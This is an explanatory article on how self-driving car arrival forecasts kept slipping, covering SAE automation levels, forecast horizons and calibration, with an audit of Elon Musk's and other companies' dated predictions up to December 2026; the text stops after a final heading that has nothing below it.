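# Self-Driving Deadlines That Kept Moving, and How to Score Forecasters Who Reset Their Dates

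## Dates, horizons and levels of driving automation

A self-driving car steers, controls its speed and watches the road without a human driver, for all or part of a trip. Carmakers, technology firms, analysts and researchers have predicted arrival dates for it since about 2012, and most of those dates passed before it arrived. Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no human driver, now operate in many US cities, so it is now possible to check the old forecasts against real arrivals. The driving record is also relevant to forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution, because people who make those forecasts also name dates and move them.

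In March 2018 Elon Musk, the chief executive of the electric-car maker Tesla, said that self-driving would cover essentially all driving "probably by end of next year", according to a second-hand list in *Self driving cars are still decades away*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board. On 3 December 2026 he told Tesla's shareholders that he was 99% confident the company's driverless system would work "everywhere on Earth next year", as Ehsan reported in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (2026). Both forecasts were for the following year, so the predicted date moved by eight years, from 2019 to 2027.

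The two waits match less closely when counted in months. March 2018 to the end of 2019 is about 21 months, and 3 December 2026 to the end of 2027 is just under 13, so the wait shortened by about eight months in almost nine years.

### Two ways to write the same forecast

A forecast's *horizon* is the time between the day it is made and the predicted date. A *fixed-date forecast* gives a calendar date, such as "by the end of 2020". A *fixed-horizon forecast* gives a length of time from the day it is made, such as "in two years". Anyone who knows when a forecast was made can convert it from one form to the other.

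Here is an invented case. An analyst predicts the arrival of driverless delivery vans on three successive New Year's Days:

| Day of the forecast | Written as a fixed-date forecast | Written as a fixed-horizon forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2018 | "by 1 January 2021" | "within three years" |
| 1 January 2019 | "by 1 January 2022" | "within three years" |
| 1 January 2020 | "by 1 January 2022" | "within two years" |

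Between 2018 and 2019 the analyst pushed her date back by a year, but a reader who saw only the fixed-horizon wording would think she had repeated her forecast. Between 2019 and 2020 she kept her date, so the fixed-horizon wording changed.

*Slippage* is the movement of a predicted date to a later one while the event has not happened. A series of forecasts has a *rolling horizon* when the forecaster's horizon stays about the same from one forecast to the next, so that the predicted date moves about a year later each year. The analyst's forecasts had a rolling horizon from 2018 to 2019 but not afterward. Musk's two statements come close to having one, since his date moved eight years later in about 8.7 years, a slip rate (years moved per year elapsed) of roughly 0.9.

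A date can also slip while the horizon shrinks. In 2016 Musk said that a Tesla would be able to drive itself from Los Angeles to New York "in ~2 years", which meant early 2018. CleanTechnica's *Honest Thinking* (2025) recounts that in February 2018, with the drive still not done, he told investors it would probably come in "three months, six months at the outside". His date had slipped by about half a year, but his horizon had fallen from two years to six months at most. One would expect this pattern from someone nearing a result, but he missed the new date too.

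Fixed-horizon wording causes two practical problems. Readers can't work out the deadline for a prediction such as "in two years" unless someone recorded when the speaker said it. The time allowed by an everyday phrase can also depend on when it is said. "By the end of next year" allows almost 24 months when said in early January, but little more than 12 when said in late December. If someone repeated the phrase every month, their horizon would shrink all year and then jump back up in January.

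### What economists mean by the same words

Economists have studied repeated forecasts for decades, but one of their terms is easy to misread here. Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, call forecasts "fixed-event" when the target stays the same and only the date of the forecast changes. For example, in April 2022 the German government predicted that Germany's economy would grow 2.2% in 2022, and in July the European Commission predicted 1.4% for the same year. In what they call "fixed-horizon" forecasting, the forecaster always looks the same distance ahead, for example by predicting each day what the temperature will be in 12 hours.

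In *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts*, Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates (2003) study fixed-event forecasts, which are repeated forecasts for the same date. Their data come from the bank Merrill Lynch, which surveyed around 70 fund managers every month. It first asked them to forecast UK inflation at a date two years away, then repeated the question each month until that date arrived. They call the opposite design "rolling-event". For example, the pollster Gallup asked every month about inflation twelve months ahead, so the target date moved with each survey. They take this use of "event" from a 1987 paper by the economist William Nordhaus.

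In all of these surveys, forecasters predict a number for a date set by the calendar. Self-driving forecasters instead predict the date of an event that is at least roughly specified. A person's successive forecasts of the same driverless car therefore form a fixed-event series in the economists' sense, whether that person says "by 2020" or "in two years". Here, "fixed-horizon" describes only the wording of a single forecast.

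A constant horizon shows that a forecaster has moved a date only if the forecasts are about the same event. Gallup's respondents looked twelve months ahead every time without having to change their minds, because each survey concerned a different month's inflation. A forecaster who says "next year" in 2018 and again in 2026 about the same event has given it a new date. Merrill Lynch set the date for the fund managers, so their horizon had to shrink by a month every month, whereas a forecaster who chooses the date can keep the horizon constant by moving the date.

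### Who watches the road, and where the car may go

A forecast needs a clearly defined event as well as a date, and "self-driving" doesn't define one clearly. People use the word for a car with no driver in it, for a car whose occupant is not driving, and for a car that performs any part of the driving. SAE International, the engineering body whose standard most of the industry follows, avoids the word for that reason. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), also called J3016, sorts driving systems into six levels according to how the driving is divided between the human and the system.

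Three pieces of the standard's vocabulary are needed to read the levels. The driving task includes steering, controlling speed, and watching for things on the road and responding to them; it leaves out choosing where to go and when. The fallback is whatever has to happen when the system fails or reaches its limits. The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which the maker designed the system, such as certain roads, districts, speeds, hours or weather. In those terms SAE International defines the levels as follows:

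| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one of the two, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who must respond when the system asks | Limited |
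| 4, high driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The difference between Level 2 and Level 4 matters most for judging forecasts. A Level 2 car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the person behind the wheel is still the driver, even on a quiet trip when they may have nothing to do. They must watch the road throughout and take over at once when something goes wrong, with or without a warning. In a Level 4 car, the same person is a passenger. SAE International gives the example of someone who falls asleep in a car whose Level 4 system works only on freeways. If the sleeper doesn't take the wheel when the freeway ends, the system brings the car to a safe stop. Level 3 is in between: the person may stop watching the road but must be ready to take over when asked. *Unsupervised driving*, a phrase that Tesla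 and its critics both use, means driving with nobody in the car responsible for watching the road or stopping the car, so no Level 2 car qualifies, however well it drives.

A car's level of automation depends on the role that its design gives to the person, so a film of the car driving fifty miles without anyone touching the wheel cannot show that it is at Level 4. A driver who ignores the road while a Level 1 system is running is neglecting the role of driver but still has it.

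Level 4 differs from Level 5 in where and when the car may drive. A Level 5 system has to cope anywhere in its region of the world, in any conditions in which a typically skilled human could reasonably drive, though it may pull over and wait out a white-out or a flooded road. A Level 4 system needs to work only within its own domain, which can be tiny. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for many decades, so a forecast of "Level 4 by 2020", read literally, was already true when it was made. In its standard, SAE advises stating the level and the domain together. A forecaster who gives only the level has not specified what is supposed to happen.

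What Musk's forecasts promise depends heavily on the level of automation he means. In 2023 he told a conference in Shanghai that Tesla would reach full self-driving, "four or five, I think later this year", as quoted in The Autopian's *Elon Musk predicts level 4 or 5 full self driving*. A taxi confined to a few districts of one city would satisfy Level 4, while Level 5 requires a car that can go practically anywhere. In October 2026, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, the company had a Level 4 target: it was aiming to bring unsupervised driving to customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, and only within the areas its robotaxis serve. Six weeks later Musk was speaking of everywhere on Earth, which is more than even Level 5 requires. He added that availability would depend on regulators, as trend.at's *Tesla sollen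 laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (2026) noted, so his forecast concerns what the software can do and leaves open whether owners may use it.

SAE International openly acknowledges a weakness in using its levels as a yardstick. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do, and no set of outside tests can determine whether the level is correct. A prototype intended for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even with an employee at the wheel ready to intervene, so a company can truthfully say it has a Level 4 car on public roads years before anyone can ride in one alone. In the standard, SAE also expressly denies that the numbers imply an order of deployment, so reaching Level 3 is no evidence that Level 4 comes next.

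As of December 2026, the driverless cars in public service fit Level 4. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had reached 14 US cities by September, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). Tesla runs a limited robotaxi service in a handful of US cities, and owners of its cars must still supervise the driving system.

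### How sure the forecaster is

"By the end of 2027" can mean that the speaker would not be very surprised if the event happened by then, thinks the odds are even, or is almost certain it will. Telling these apart requires a *probability distribution* over dates, which states how likely the event is to have happened by each year. Suppose the analyst of the delivery vans gives them a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2031 and 80% by the end of 2040, with a 5% chance that they never arrive. Her *median date* is the end of 2031, when the cumulative probability reaches 50%. She thinks the vans are as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or not at all. She can't calculate an average date because "never" has no year, which is one reason to quote medians.

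Musk's December 2026 statement gives one point on such a curve, a 99% chance by the end of 2027. His median date is presumably much earlier. In March 2018 he had said only "probably", which could mean any probability above 50%. The two statements sound alike and have the same horizon, but the later one is far more confident, and its target is if anything harder.

Economic forecasts given as single numbers mislead in much the same way, because a forecast for next year looks as certain as one for this year. Krüger and Plett imagine a forecaster who in mid-September predicts growth of 2.1% for the current year and 1.7% for the next. From past forecast errors on German data, they estimate that a range with an 80% chance of containing the true figure would run from 1.75% to 2.45% for the current year and from −0.3% to 3.7% for the next, which is more than five times as wide.

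*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. Krüger and Plett checked their ranges this way and found that the outcomes fell inside them about as often as they should. Someone who is "99% confident" should be wrong about once in a hundred such statements. A single miss does not prove bad calibration, though it is much stronger evidence of it at 99% than at 50%.

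A calibrated forecaster's median dates pass unmet half the time, so one miss is weak evidence of poor calibration, but several in a row are stronger evidence. If a calibrated forecaster sets a new median only after the previous date has passed, the chance of missing three in a row is one in eight, and the chance of missing five is one in thirty-two.

That sum works only because each new forecast covers time the earlier ones did not. Five forecasts of "two years" made in five consecutive months cover almost the same period, so it would be wrong to count them as five separate failures. Similarly, in Krüger and Plett's model of growth forecasts, errors are typically linked if the spans from forecast to target overlap. Bakhshi and colleagues add that a single shock shortly before the outcome can throw off every forecast of that event in the same direction.

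## Recording forecasts so that they can be checked: Tesla, 2013 to 2026

To judge how far a date has slipped, or whether a forecaster is calibrated, someone must first record the forecasts in a form that can be checked later. This takes care, because people who collect failed predictions tend to keep a striking phrase and a year but leave out the qualification in the next sentence.

Elon Musk's statements about Tesla are good material to practice on because they are the longest series by a single speaker. He has given dates since 2013, more than once in most years. He gave many of them on quarterly earnings calls with investors, so transcripts exist.

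### Making an entry

On Tesla's earnings call of 23 July 2025, Musk said that by the end of the year the company would "probably have autonomous ride hailing in probably half the population of the U.S." In the next sentence he added, "That's at least our goal subject to regulatory approvals." An auditor would file the two sentences like this:

| Field | What to write | The July 2025 entry |
|---|---|---|
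| Words | The exact words, with the sentences on either side | Both sentences, in full |
| Date and occasion | The day, and where a recording or transcript is | 23 July 2025, earnings call |
| Event | What has to be true, where and for whom | Tesla offers driverless rides in places where half of Americans live |
| Target date | The last day the words allow | 31 December 2025 |
| Confidence | The speaker's own phrase or number | "Probably", twice |
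| Conditions | What has to happen first | Regulators approve |
| Kind | Forecast, goal or plan | A forecast, restated as a goal |

Leaving out a neighboring sentence can change the meaning of an entry. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* includes a reader's comment that quotes the sentence about half the population but omits the one about regulators, so anyone copying from the comment would record an unconditional forecast. Headline writers also drop qualifiers. In March 2018, the news site Electrek ran Musk's forecast for the end of 2019 without the "probably" that appears in the fuller quotation on the Straight Dope message board.

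A summary can make a forecast easier to meet than the original. On a call in October 2025, Musk gave a target for taking the safety drivers out of Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Texas. According to one summary, in a thread that hemiarch started on a Cybertruck owners' forum, Tesla would *start* removing them at the end of 2025. Another member then quoted Musk as expecting "no safety drivers in at least large parts of Austin" by the end of the year. An automated summary by VectorShift left out the word "large". Removing the safety driver from one car on December 31 would satisfy the forum summary, and removing them from one neighborhood would satisfy VectorShift's, but neither would meet the target Musk gave. The forum summary also gave the second quarter of 2025 as the expected date of a software release, although that quarter had ended almost four months before the call.

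Even a summary printed above a full transcript can mislead. The one in Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* describes the Austin fleet as supervised but then attributes a quarter of a million unsupervised miles to it, although safety monitors were riding in those cars at the time.

The day of the statement matters most for fixed-horizon forecasts. In a 2017 TED interview, Musk said that people would be able to sleep in a moving Tesla in about two years. CleanTechnica dates the talk to March, TED published its account on 28 April, and motoring sites reported the remark on 1 May. An auditor who works from news reports could easily record this one interview as three forecasts.

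The event should be something an outsider can observe, and the auditor should write the *resolution criterion*, the rule for deciding whether it has happened, before looking up the outcome. Musk's April 2019 forecast of more than a million robotaxis on the road passes this test because outsiders can count cars. In July 2020 he said he was confident of completing the "basic functionality for level five autonomy" that year, but only Tesla could say what counted as basic. Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that the software was not capable of autonomous driving, as Car and Driver reported in March 2021. Some forecasts can't be checked at all, such as Musk's January 2024 prediction that the value of Tesla's software would "probably this year" become obvious to other carmakers, because outsiders can't observe what carmakers find obvious.

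When a speaker gives a range of dates, the auditor should record both ends. In April 2019 Musk said "maybe a year and three months, but next year for sure", which gives a best guess of July 2020 and a deadline of 31 December 2020. Some well-known dates are less well supported. In October 2014 he said that people would be able to get into a car, fall asleep and wake up at their destination. Later lists quote this prediction with the year 2023, but the quoted sentence contains no year, and 2023 comes from the headline of HuffPost UK's report.

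It is safest to record a forecaster's confidence in the original words and leave any conversion into numbers for later. One CleanTechnica reader asks how many years to add for "fairly confident", "quite confident" and "probably", and there is no agreed answer. The wording should still affect the score. In February 2019 Musk said he was certain that full self-driving would be "feature complete" that year, and added, "That is not a question mark." In July 2023 he forecast better-than-human driving by the end of the year but said, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time." He missed both dates, and the earlier miss should count more against him because he had claimed to be certain.

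Few forecasts in the series include a probability. The 99% forecast of December 2026 does, and at the same meeting Musk said he would be "shocked" if the software did not work everywhere the following year, according to trend.at. In October 2025, according to hemiarch's thread, he was 100% confident that Tesla would solve unsupervised driving at a better-than-human level of safety. He gave no date, so that statement can never be proved wrong and does not belong in the record.

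Recording a forecast with conditions takes more judgment. In June 2016 Musk said that Tesla was "less than two years away from complete autonomy" and that regulators would take "at least another year". This becomes two entries, one about technology with a deadline of June 2018, and one about regulators with no deadline, because "at least" sets only the earliest date.

If a forecast's condition fails, it is fairer to void the entry than to count a miss, so the auditor has to check what prevented the predicted outcome. In the San Francisco Bay Area, every Tesla robotaxi still carried a safety driver in October 2026 because California's rules required one. Lambert attributes this to Tesla's reluctance to give the state the data it requires for any system above Level 2. If he is right, Tesla could have removed part of the obstacle itself, and voiding a forecast because of the state's rules would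 be too generous.

The last field separates three kinds of statement. A forecast is what the speaker expects, a goal is what the speaker is aiming for, and a plan is a step the speaker's own organization intends to take. A speaker can miss a goal without having believed anything false. But a speaker can also call a forecast a goal to make it safer, as Musk did within two sentences in July 2025. One solution is to label each entry by its wording and then check whether leaving out the goals changes the result.

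### The record

The statements below are Musk's, except the one from October 2026, which came from Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI. "Open" means that the target date had not passed by 6 December 2026.

| Said | Event | Target date | Confidence and conditions | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2013 | Teslas drive themselves for "90 percent of miles" | Sep 2016 | "Should be able to" | Forecast | Missed |
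| Oct 2014 | An occupant can sleep until the car arrives | End of 2023 | "I think" | Forecast | Missed |
| Dec 2015, magazine interview | "Complete autonomy" | Dec 2017 | "I think" | Forecast | Missed |
| Oct 2016, to reporters | A demonstration drive from Los Angeles to New York with no human touch, charging included | End of 2017 | "I feel pretty good" | Goal | Missed |
| 7 Feb 2018, earnings call | A coast-to-coast drive | Aug 2018 at the latest | "Probably" | Forecast | Missed |
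| 22 Apr 2019, Tesla's Autonomy Day | Over a million robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | "For sure"; not in every jurisdiction | Forecast | Missed |
| Jul 2020 | Basic functionality for Level 5 | End of 2020 | "I remain confident" | Forecast | Missed |
| 27 Jan 2021, earnings call | The car drives itself more reliably than a human | End of 2021 | "Highly confident" | Forecast | Missed |
| Aug 2022 | Self-driving "in wide release" in the US | End of 2022 | "Trying to ideally"; Europe depends on regulators | Goal | Partly met |
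| 16 May 2023, CNBC interview | Full autonomy | End of 2023 | "It does look like" | Forecast | Missed |
| 29 Jan 2025, earnings call | A paid, unsupervised service in Austin | Jun 2025 | "We're going to be" | Plan | Partly met |
| 23 Jul 2025, earnings call | Driverless rides for half the US population | End of 2025 | "Probably"; regulators | Forecast and goal | Missed |
| 23 Jul 2025, earnings call | Owners can add their cars to Tesla's robotaxi fleet | End of 2026 | "Confidently" | Forecast | Open |
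| 28 Jan 2026, earnings call | Production starts on the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals | Apr 2026 | "We expect" | Plan | Met |
| 28 Jan 2026, earnings call | Fully autonomous cars in a quarter to a half of the US | End of 2026 | "Probably"; regulators | Forecast | Open |
| 21 Oct 2026, earnings call (Elluswamy) | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars, inside robotaxi zones | Jun 2027 | "Somewhere around" | Plan | Open |
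| 3 Dec 2026, shareholder meeting | Unsupervised driving works everywhere on Earth | End of 2027 | 99%; availability depends on regulators | Forecast | Open |

In total, ten targets were missed, two were partly met, one was met and four are still open. Leaving out everything Musk called a goal would remove at most two of the misses, so that label hardly affects the result.

Musk's target date moved earlier before it began to slip. In October 2014 his forecast pointed to 2023. A year later he expected full autonomy "in about three years", and by December 2015 he expected it in two. His date was now about six years earlier than it had been fourteen months before, and the long run of postponements began from there. A record that started in December 2015 would omit his most cautious forecast.

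Every year from 2020 to 2023, Musk said "this year", but about different things. In 2020 he meant basic functionality, in 2021 reliability beyond a human's, in April 2022 cameras and neural networks matching human ability, and in 2023 full autonomy. The record should keep these original events separate so that readers can decide for themselves whether they amount to one promise, as a critic could reasonably argue.

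Musk's forecasts of a coast-to-coast drive show why a record should include the predicted event as well as the date. In January 2016 he said that within two years customers would be able to summon their cars from across the country, and that the cars would charge themselves on the way. In October 2016 he set a different goal, a single demonstration drive by the end of 2017, and in April 2017 he narrowed the date to November or December. In February 2018 he said it would take six more months at most. According to CleanTechnica, he said in 2019 that Tesla could have done the drive in 2018 by more or less gaming it, but that customers' cars would be able to make the trip later that year.

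The four deadlines look like a single promise that kept changing when they are listed together, but they belong to two forecasts. The demonstration slipped by eight months, from December 2017 to August 2018, and then disappeared. The product slipped by nearly two years, from January 2018 to the end of 2019. CleanTechnica's reader adds that a coast-to-coast drive appears to have taken place about nine years after the 2016 forecasts, with people doing the charging. That drive doesn't meet the terms of the October 2016 forecast, which ruled out a human touch even at the charger.

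### Targets that Tesla partly met

In August 2022 Musk said he was trying to get self-driving into wide release in the US by the end of the year. In November Tesla opened its "Full Self-Driving" beta software to every North American owner who had paid for it. Until then it had restricted access to buyers who scored high on its own measure of safe driving. The release was wide and on time, but the software was only at Level 2. Whether an auditor should record a hit or a miss therefore depends on whether "self-driving" is read as Tesla's product name or as a description of what the car does.

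The Austin launch raises the same problem with more at stake. On the call of 29 January 2025, Musk announced a paid, unsupervised service in the city for June, with other US cities to follow soon after, as Fortune (2025) summarized it. In its letter to shareholders that day, Tesla wrote more vaguely of beginning to launch the robotaxi business "later this year in parts of the U.S.", according to CleanTechnica. Tesla opened the paid service in Austin on 22 June, as Musk had announced. However, it admitted only invited passengers, and the driving was supervised, because an employee in the front passenger seat had a button to stop the car and was responsible for doing so. Tesla began running some cars without a monitor in January 2026, seven months late by the wording of the call.

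For entries like these, the auditor should treat "partly met" as a placeholder and record which parts of the statement came true and on what day. Readers with a stricter or looser criterion can then reach their own verdict without repeating the research.

Between July and October 2025, Musk scaled back his target for the end of the year without changing the date. In July he spoke of half the US population. Tesla's Austin cars had by then driven a little over 7,000 miles, according to Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript*. By October the target was 8 to 10 metropolitan areas, according to VectorShift's summary, with approvals pending in Nevada, Florida and Arizona. A record that tracked only dates would not show this change.

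### Targets for December 2026

On 6 December 2026, several of Tesla's targets were 25 days from their deadline of 31 December. It is better to leave an entry open until its date passes, however unlikely success looks, because an auditor who closes entries early will tend to close the ones they already expect to fail.

In April 2025 Musk predicted "millions of Teslas operating fully autonomously" in the second half of 2026. By 4 December 2026 Tesla had registered fewer than 2,000 driverless vehicles in Texas, where most of its driverless service runs. His January 2026 forecast, which also mentioned dozens of major cities, was similarly far from being met. Both entries will almost certainly become misses in January, and there is no harm in leaving them unscored until then.

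Tesla has already replaced the date in the entry about owners' cars. In July 2025 Musk said that owners would "confidently" be able to add their cars to the robotaxi fleet in 2026. In October 2026 a shareholder asked when unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars, and Elluswamy answered "somewhere around Q2 next year" (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet* (Mehrotra, 2026) describes that step as the first customer-owned Model Ys joining the fleet, which is close to what Musk had promised for 2026, but six months later. Elluswamy's answer goes in as a new entry, because overwriting the old one would erase Musk's 2026 date a few weeks before it could be marked as missed.

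The term "customers' cars" also needs a definition before the outcome is known. Tesla has acknowledged that cars with its older Hardware 3 computer cannot support unsupervised driving. Lambert notes that on the same call, the company skipped a question about upgrades for owners of those cars. If the feature arrives in 2027 only for newer Model Ys, some people will call the forecast a success even though other customers are still waiting for something they paid for.

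A smaller target could be scored as met or missed, depending on the criterion. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, reported in October that the Cybercab might reach customers by the end of the year. Tesla opened invitation-only orders in November at $29,990. On 3 December Musk said that Tesla would sell "a few" that month and more in 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026), which adds that the software for owners to recover a stuck car was not ready. Ehsan reports that Musk also described Tesla as "a little bit slow on selling Cybercab". Three cars delivered by 31 December would satisfy "a few", but three paid orders would not if the criterion is delivery, so the auditor has to choose between orders and deliveries before January.

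Musk has also forecast regulators' decisions. 刘 (2026), in *特斯拉股东大会划重点*, a report for China's National Business Daily, notes that in January 2026 Musk expected Europe and China to approve Tesla's supervised software in February. In December he was hoping for EU-wide and Chinese approval by the end of the month. The February forecast failed, but the European part had since come partly true. Ehsan, citing Tesla's third-quarter filing, reports that nine EU countries had approved the software. A resolution criterion should specify in advance whether "approved in Europe" means approval in nine countries or all 27.

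### Targets that Tesla met

In October 2014 Musk said that Teslas would probably be able to drive themselves for 90 percent of miles the following year, "for sure highway travel". Tesla released Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, for highways in October 2015. This fulfilled the highway part of his forecast, though with a driver supervising.

In June 2025 Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's house on the 28th. A Model Y made the trip of about 15 miles, and Musk said that nobody was on board or had assisted it remotely. Tesla then switched the car back to its supervised software. In January 2026 he expected Cybercab production to begin in April, and it did, at a rate he called "very slow". The April start also fulfilled a looser forecast from October 2024, when he expected production in 2026 and admitted that he tends "to be a little optimistic with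 time frames".

These forecasts probably succeeded because they predicted events that Tesla could largely control. Tesla can start an assembly line or release a driver-assistance feature at whatever standard it has reached, and it can choose the route for a single trip, but it cannot simply decide that a car is safer than a human driver. Short horizons do not explain the successes, because the "this year" forecasts from 2020 to 2023 also had horizons of a few months to a year, and they failed.

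According to CleanTechnica, Musk had already said in November 2018 that cars would probably be able to deliver themselves to customers by the end of 2019 if regulators allowed it. A record that begins in 2025 leaves out this forecast and shows self-delivery happening on schedule, although measured against the 2018 forecast it first happened five and a half years late, and only once.

### Who compiled the list

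Most people who compile Musk's forecasts do so because the forecasts failed, and CleanTechnica's title explicitly mentions missed targets. This creates *selection bias*, because a forecast's outcome affects its chance of being listed. A missed deadline makes a good story, while few people remember that a factory opened in the predicted month. Admirers tend to list the forecasts that came true, which biases their lists in the other direction.

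The compiler's choice of which forecasts to include has a large effect on the success rate. Of the eleven entries in the table that Tesla clearly met or clearly missed, it met one. Adding the highway system of 2015 and the factory delivery of 2025 raises the rate to three out of thirteen. Adding the dozen or more other missed forecasts that Musk made between 2014 and 2025 brings it back down to roughly one in ten.

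The remedy is to choose the sources before knowing what they contain. An auditor could record every dated statement about automated driving, however dull, from every Tesla earnings call and shareholder meeting since 2013. The July 2025 call alone would yield at least three: ride-hailing for half the US population by the end of 2025, unsupervised personal use "in certain geographies" by the same date, and owners' cars in the fleet by the end of 2026. Repeated statements should be recorded too, and marked as repeats, because it is also informative when a forecaster keeps the same date for a year.

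Even if the list is incomplete, ten documented misses are enough to refute the claim that Musk's dates are reliable, and a full run of statements about one event can show how its date moved. A list of misses cannot show how often he is right, or whether he is worse than other forecasters. Musk was also not chosen at random, since people compiled his record because of his fame and his missed dates.

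## What other companies, analysts and surveyed experts predicted

We need other people's forecasts about the same technology in the same years to tell whether Musk was unusually optimistic or the whole field was. Few others gave dates as often as he did, so it is more useful to compare groups: the firms building the cars, market analysts, surveyed specialists and the general public.

### Google and Waymo

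At Google's headquarters on 25 September 2012, California's governor signed a bill allowing tests of driverless cars on the state's roads. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said there that you could "count on one hand the number of years" before people would be able to experience the technology, according to the Mountain View Voice's *Governor visits Google, signs bill to OK driverless cars* (2012). That puts his deadline at September 2017 at the latest. The predicted event is less clear than the date, because a single test ride would let someone "experience" a driverless car. Brin added that Google's cars had gone about 50,000 miles without a human having to step in for safety, which he said was not good enough.

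Chris Urmson, who directed the project, used his son's age as a deadline. At the TED conference in March 2015, he said his son was 11 and due to take his driving test in "four and a half years", and that his team was committed to making sure he didn't, as the BBC's *TED 2015* (2015) reported. That October he told journalists his son was 12 and a self-driving car might be on sale in about four years, according to Levin (2015), in *Google's self-driving cars are coming sooner than you think*. Both statements point to the autumn of 2019, so he had not changed his date. He described it as a goal, and he missed it, because nobody could buy a self-driving car in 2019.

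Google's project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. In October 2020, Waymo opened fully driverless rides to the public in some suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. That was three years after Brin's deadline and one year after Urmson's, and the service covered far fewer roads than a driver would want to use.

Urmson had by then left to run Aurora Innovation, which he co-founded in 2017. Insurance Thought Leadership's *When Will the Driverless Car Arrive?* recounts a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University in which he predicted self-driving services in "certain communities" within five years. He gave the lecture after Aurora was founded, so the five years ended in 2022 at the earliest. Waymo's taxis were running near Phoenix by then, so the forecast came true. It was easier to meet than his earlier goal of a car that could replace a driver's license, because it required only a taxi service in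 a few places.

In March 2018 Waymo announced that up to 20,000 electric Jaguars would start joining its driverless service in 2020, and that they could provide a million trips a day. By May 2025 it had 1,500 of them and was building 2,000 more, according to the roboticist Rodney Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026). *Where to next?*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, counts more than 450,000 robotaxi rides a week in the US, or about 64,000 a day across all companies. Anyone who planned around Waymo's figures would have expected more than ten times as many cars and rides as there were five years after 2020. Waymo cannot have missed its fleet target, though, because "up to 20,000" literally allows any smaller number.

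Waymo's recent short-term plans have proved more reliable. Brooks notes that it promised to add Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and did so. It then promised five more US cities for 2026, for a total of ten, and had reached 14 by September. These plans were easier to keep because the company already had a working service to extend.

### Carmakers and ride-hailing companies

Seven other firms made forecasts for 2019, 2020 or 2021:

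| Firm | Said | Event | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan | Aug 2013 | Autonomous driving in several models | 2020 | Missed, after a move to 2022 |
| Baidu | 2015 | Driverless cars on sale to Chinese consumers | 2020 | Missed |
| BMW | Jul 2016 | Fully automated cars in production | 2021 | Missed |
| Ford | Aug 2016 | Cars with no steering wheel or pedals in a commercial ride service | 2021 | Missed |
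| Lyft | 2016 | Most Lyft trips take place in fully autonomous cars | 2021 | Missed |
| Honda | 2017 | A Level 3 car on the market | 2020 | Three months late |
| General Motors (GM) | Nov 2017 | A robotaxi service at scale in dense cities | 2019 | Missed |

Nissan's chief executive, Carlos Ghosn, committed the company to being ready to introduce "Autonomous Drive" by 2020. He cited his 2007 pledge to deliver a mass-market zero-emission car by 2010, and said that Nissan's Leaf had since become the best-selling electric car in history. Autoblog's *Nissan promising autonomous car production by 2020* (2013), which quoted him, called the new promise far more complex than a new drivetrain. Nissan's own announcement (2013) mentioned multiple vehicles by 2020 and set a goal of extending the technology across its model range within two vehicle generations.

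In November 2017 Nissan changed the date to 2022, according to *When will most cars be able to drive fully automatically?* (Bazilinskyy, Kyriakidis and colleagues, 2019), a survey paper that also collects manufacturers' forecasts. The date had slipped by two years in a little over four, a slip rate of about 0.5, so the time left until Nissan's date was still shrinking. The company repeated the 2022 date in March 2018 and missed it too.

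BMW kept its 2021 date but promised less automation. In July 2016 it predicted that its first fully automated cars would be in production by 2021. By September 2018, according to Bazilinskyy and colleagues, the model planned for 2021 was only "highly automated", with a steering wheel that would retract slightly while the system was driving.

Ford was unusually specific in forecasting a Level 4 car for 2021 that would work within a fixed area. It named both the level and the kind of domain, as SAE International advises. Ford's chief technical officer said that customers were unlikely to be able to buy a car without a steering wheel or pedals before 2025, and he was right. In 2019 Ford's chief executive admitted, "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles." But in May of that year the company's website still listed 2021, so that was Ford's *standing forecast*, the latest forecast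 it had given and not withdrawn. Argo AI, the self-driving company that Ford and Volkswagen backed, shut down in 2022.

GM came closer than the table suggests. Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary, postponed the 2019 launch and began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. Brooks credits it with the first regular service in the downtown of a major US city. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and GM suspended operations later that year. It disbanded Cruise in December 2024. Judged only by when its service began, Cruise was about two and a half years late, but by the end of 2024 the service no longer existed.

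The forecasts by Baidu, Lyft and Honda come from a 2021 Gizmodo retrospective. Lyft's president, John Zimmer, made the boldest of the three, predicting that driverless cars would carry most of the company's passengers within five years. Lyft sold its self-driving unit in the year of the deadline. Honda promised only Level 3, and it delivered its car in March 2021.

### Two lists of failed forecasts

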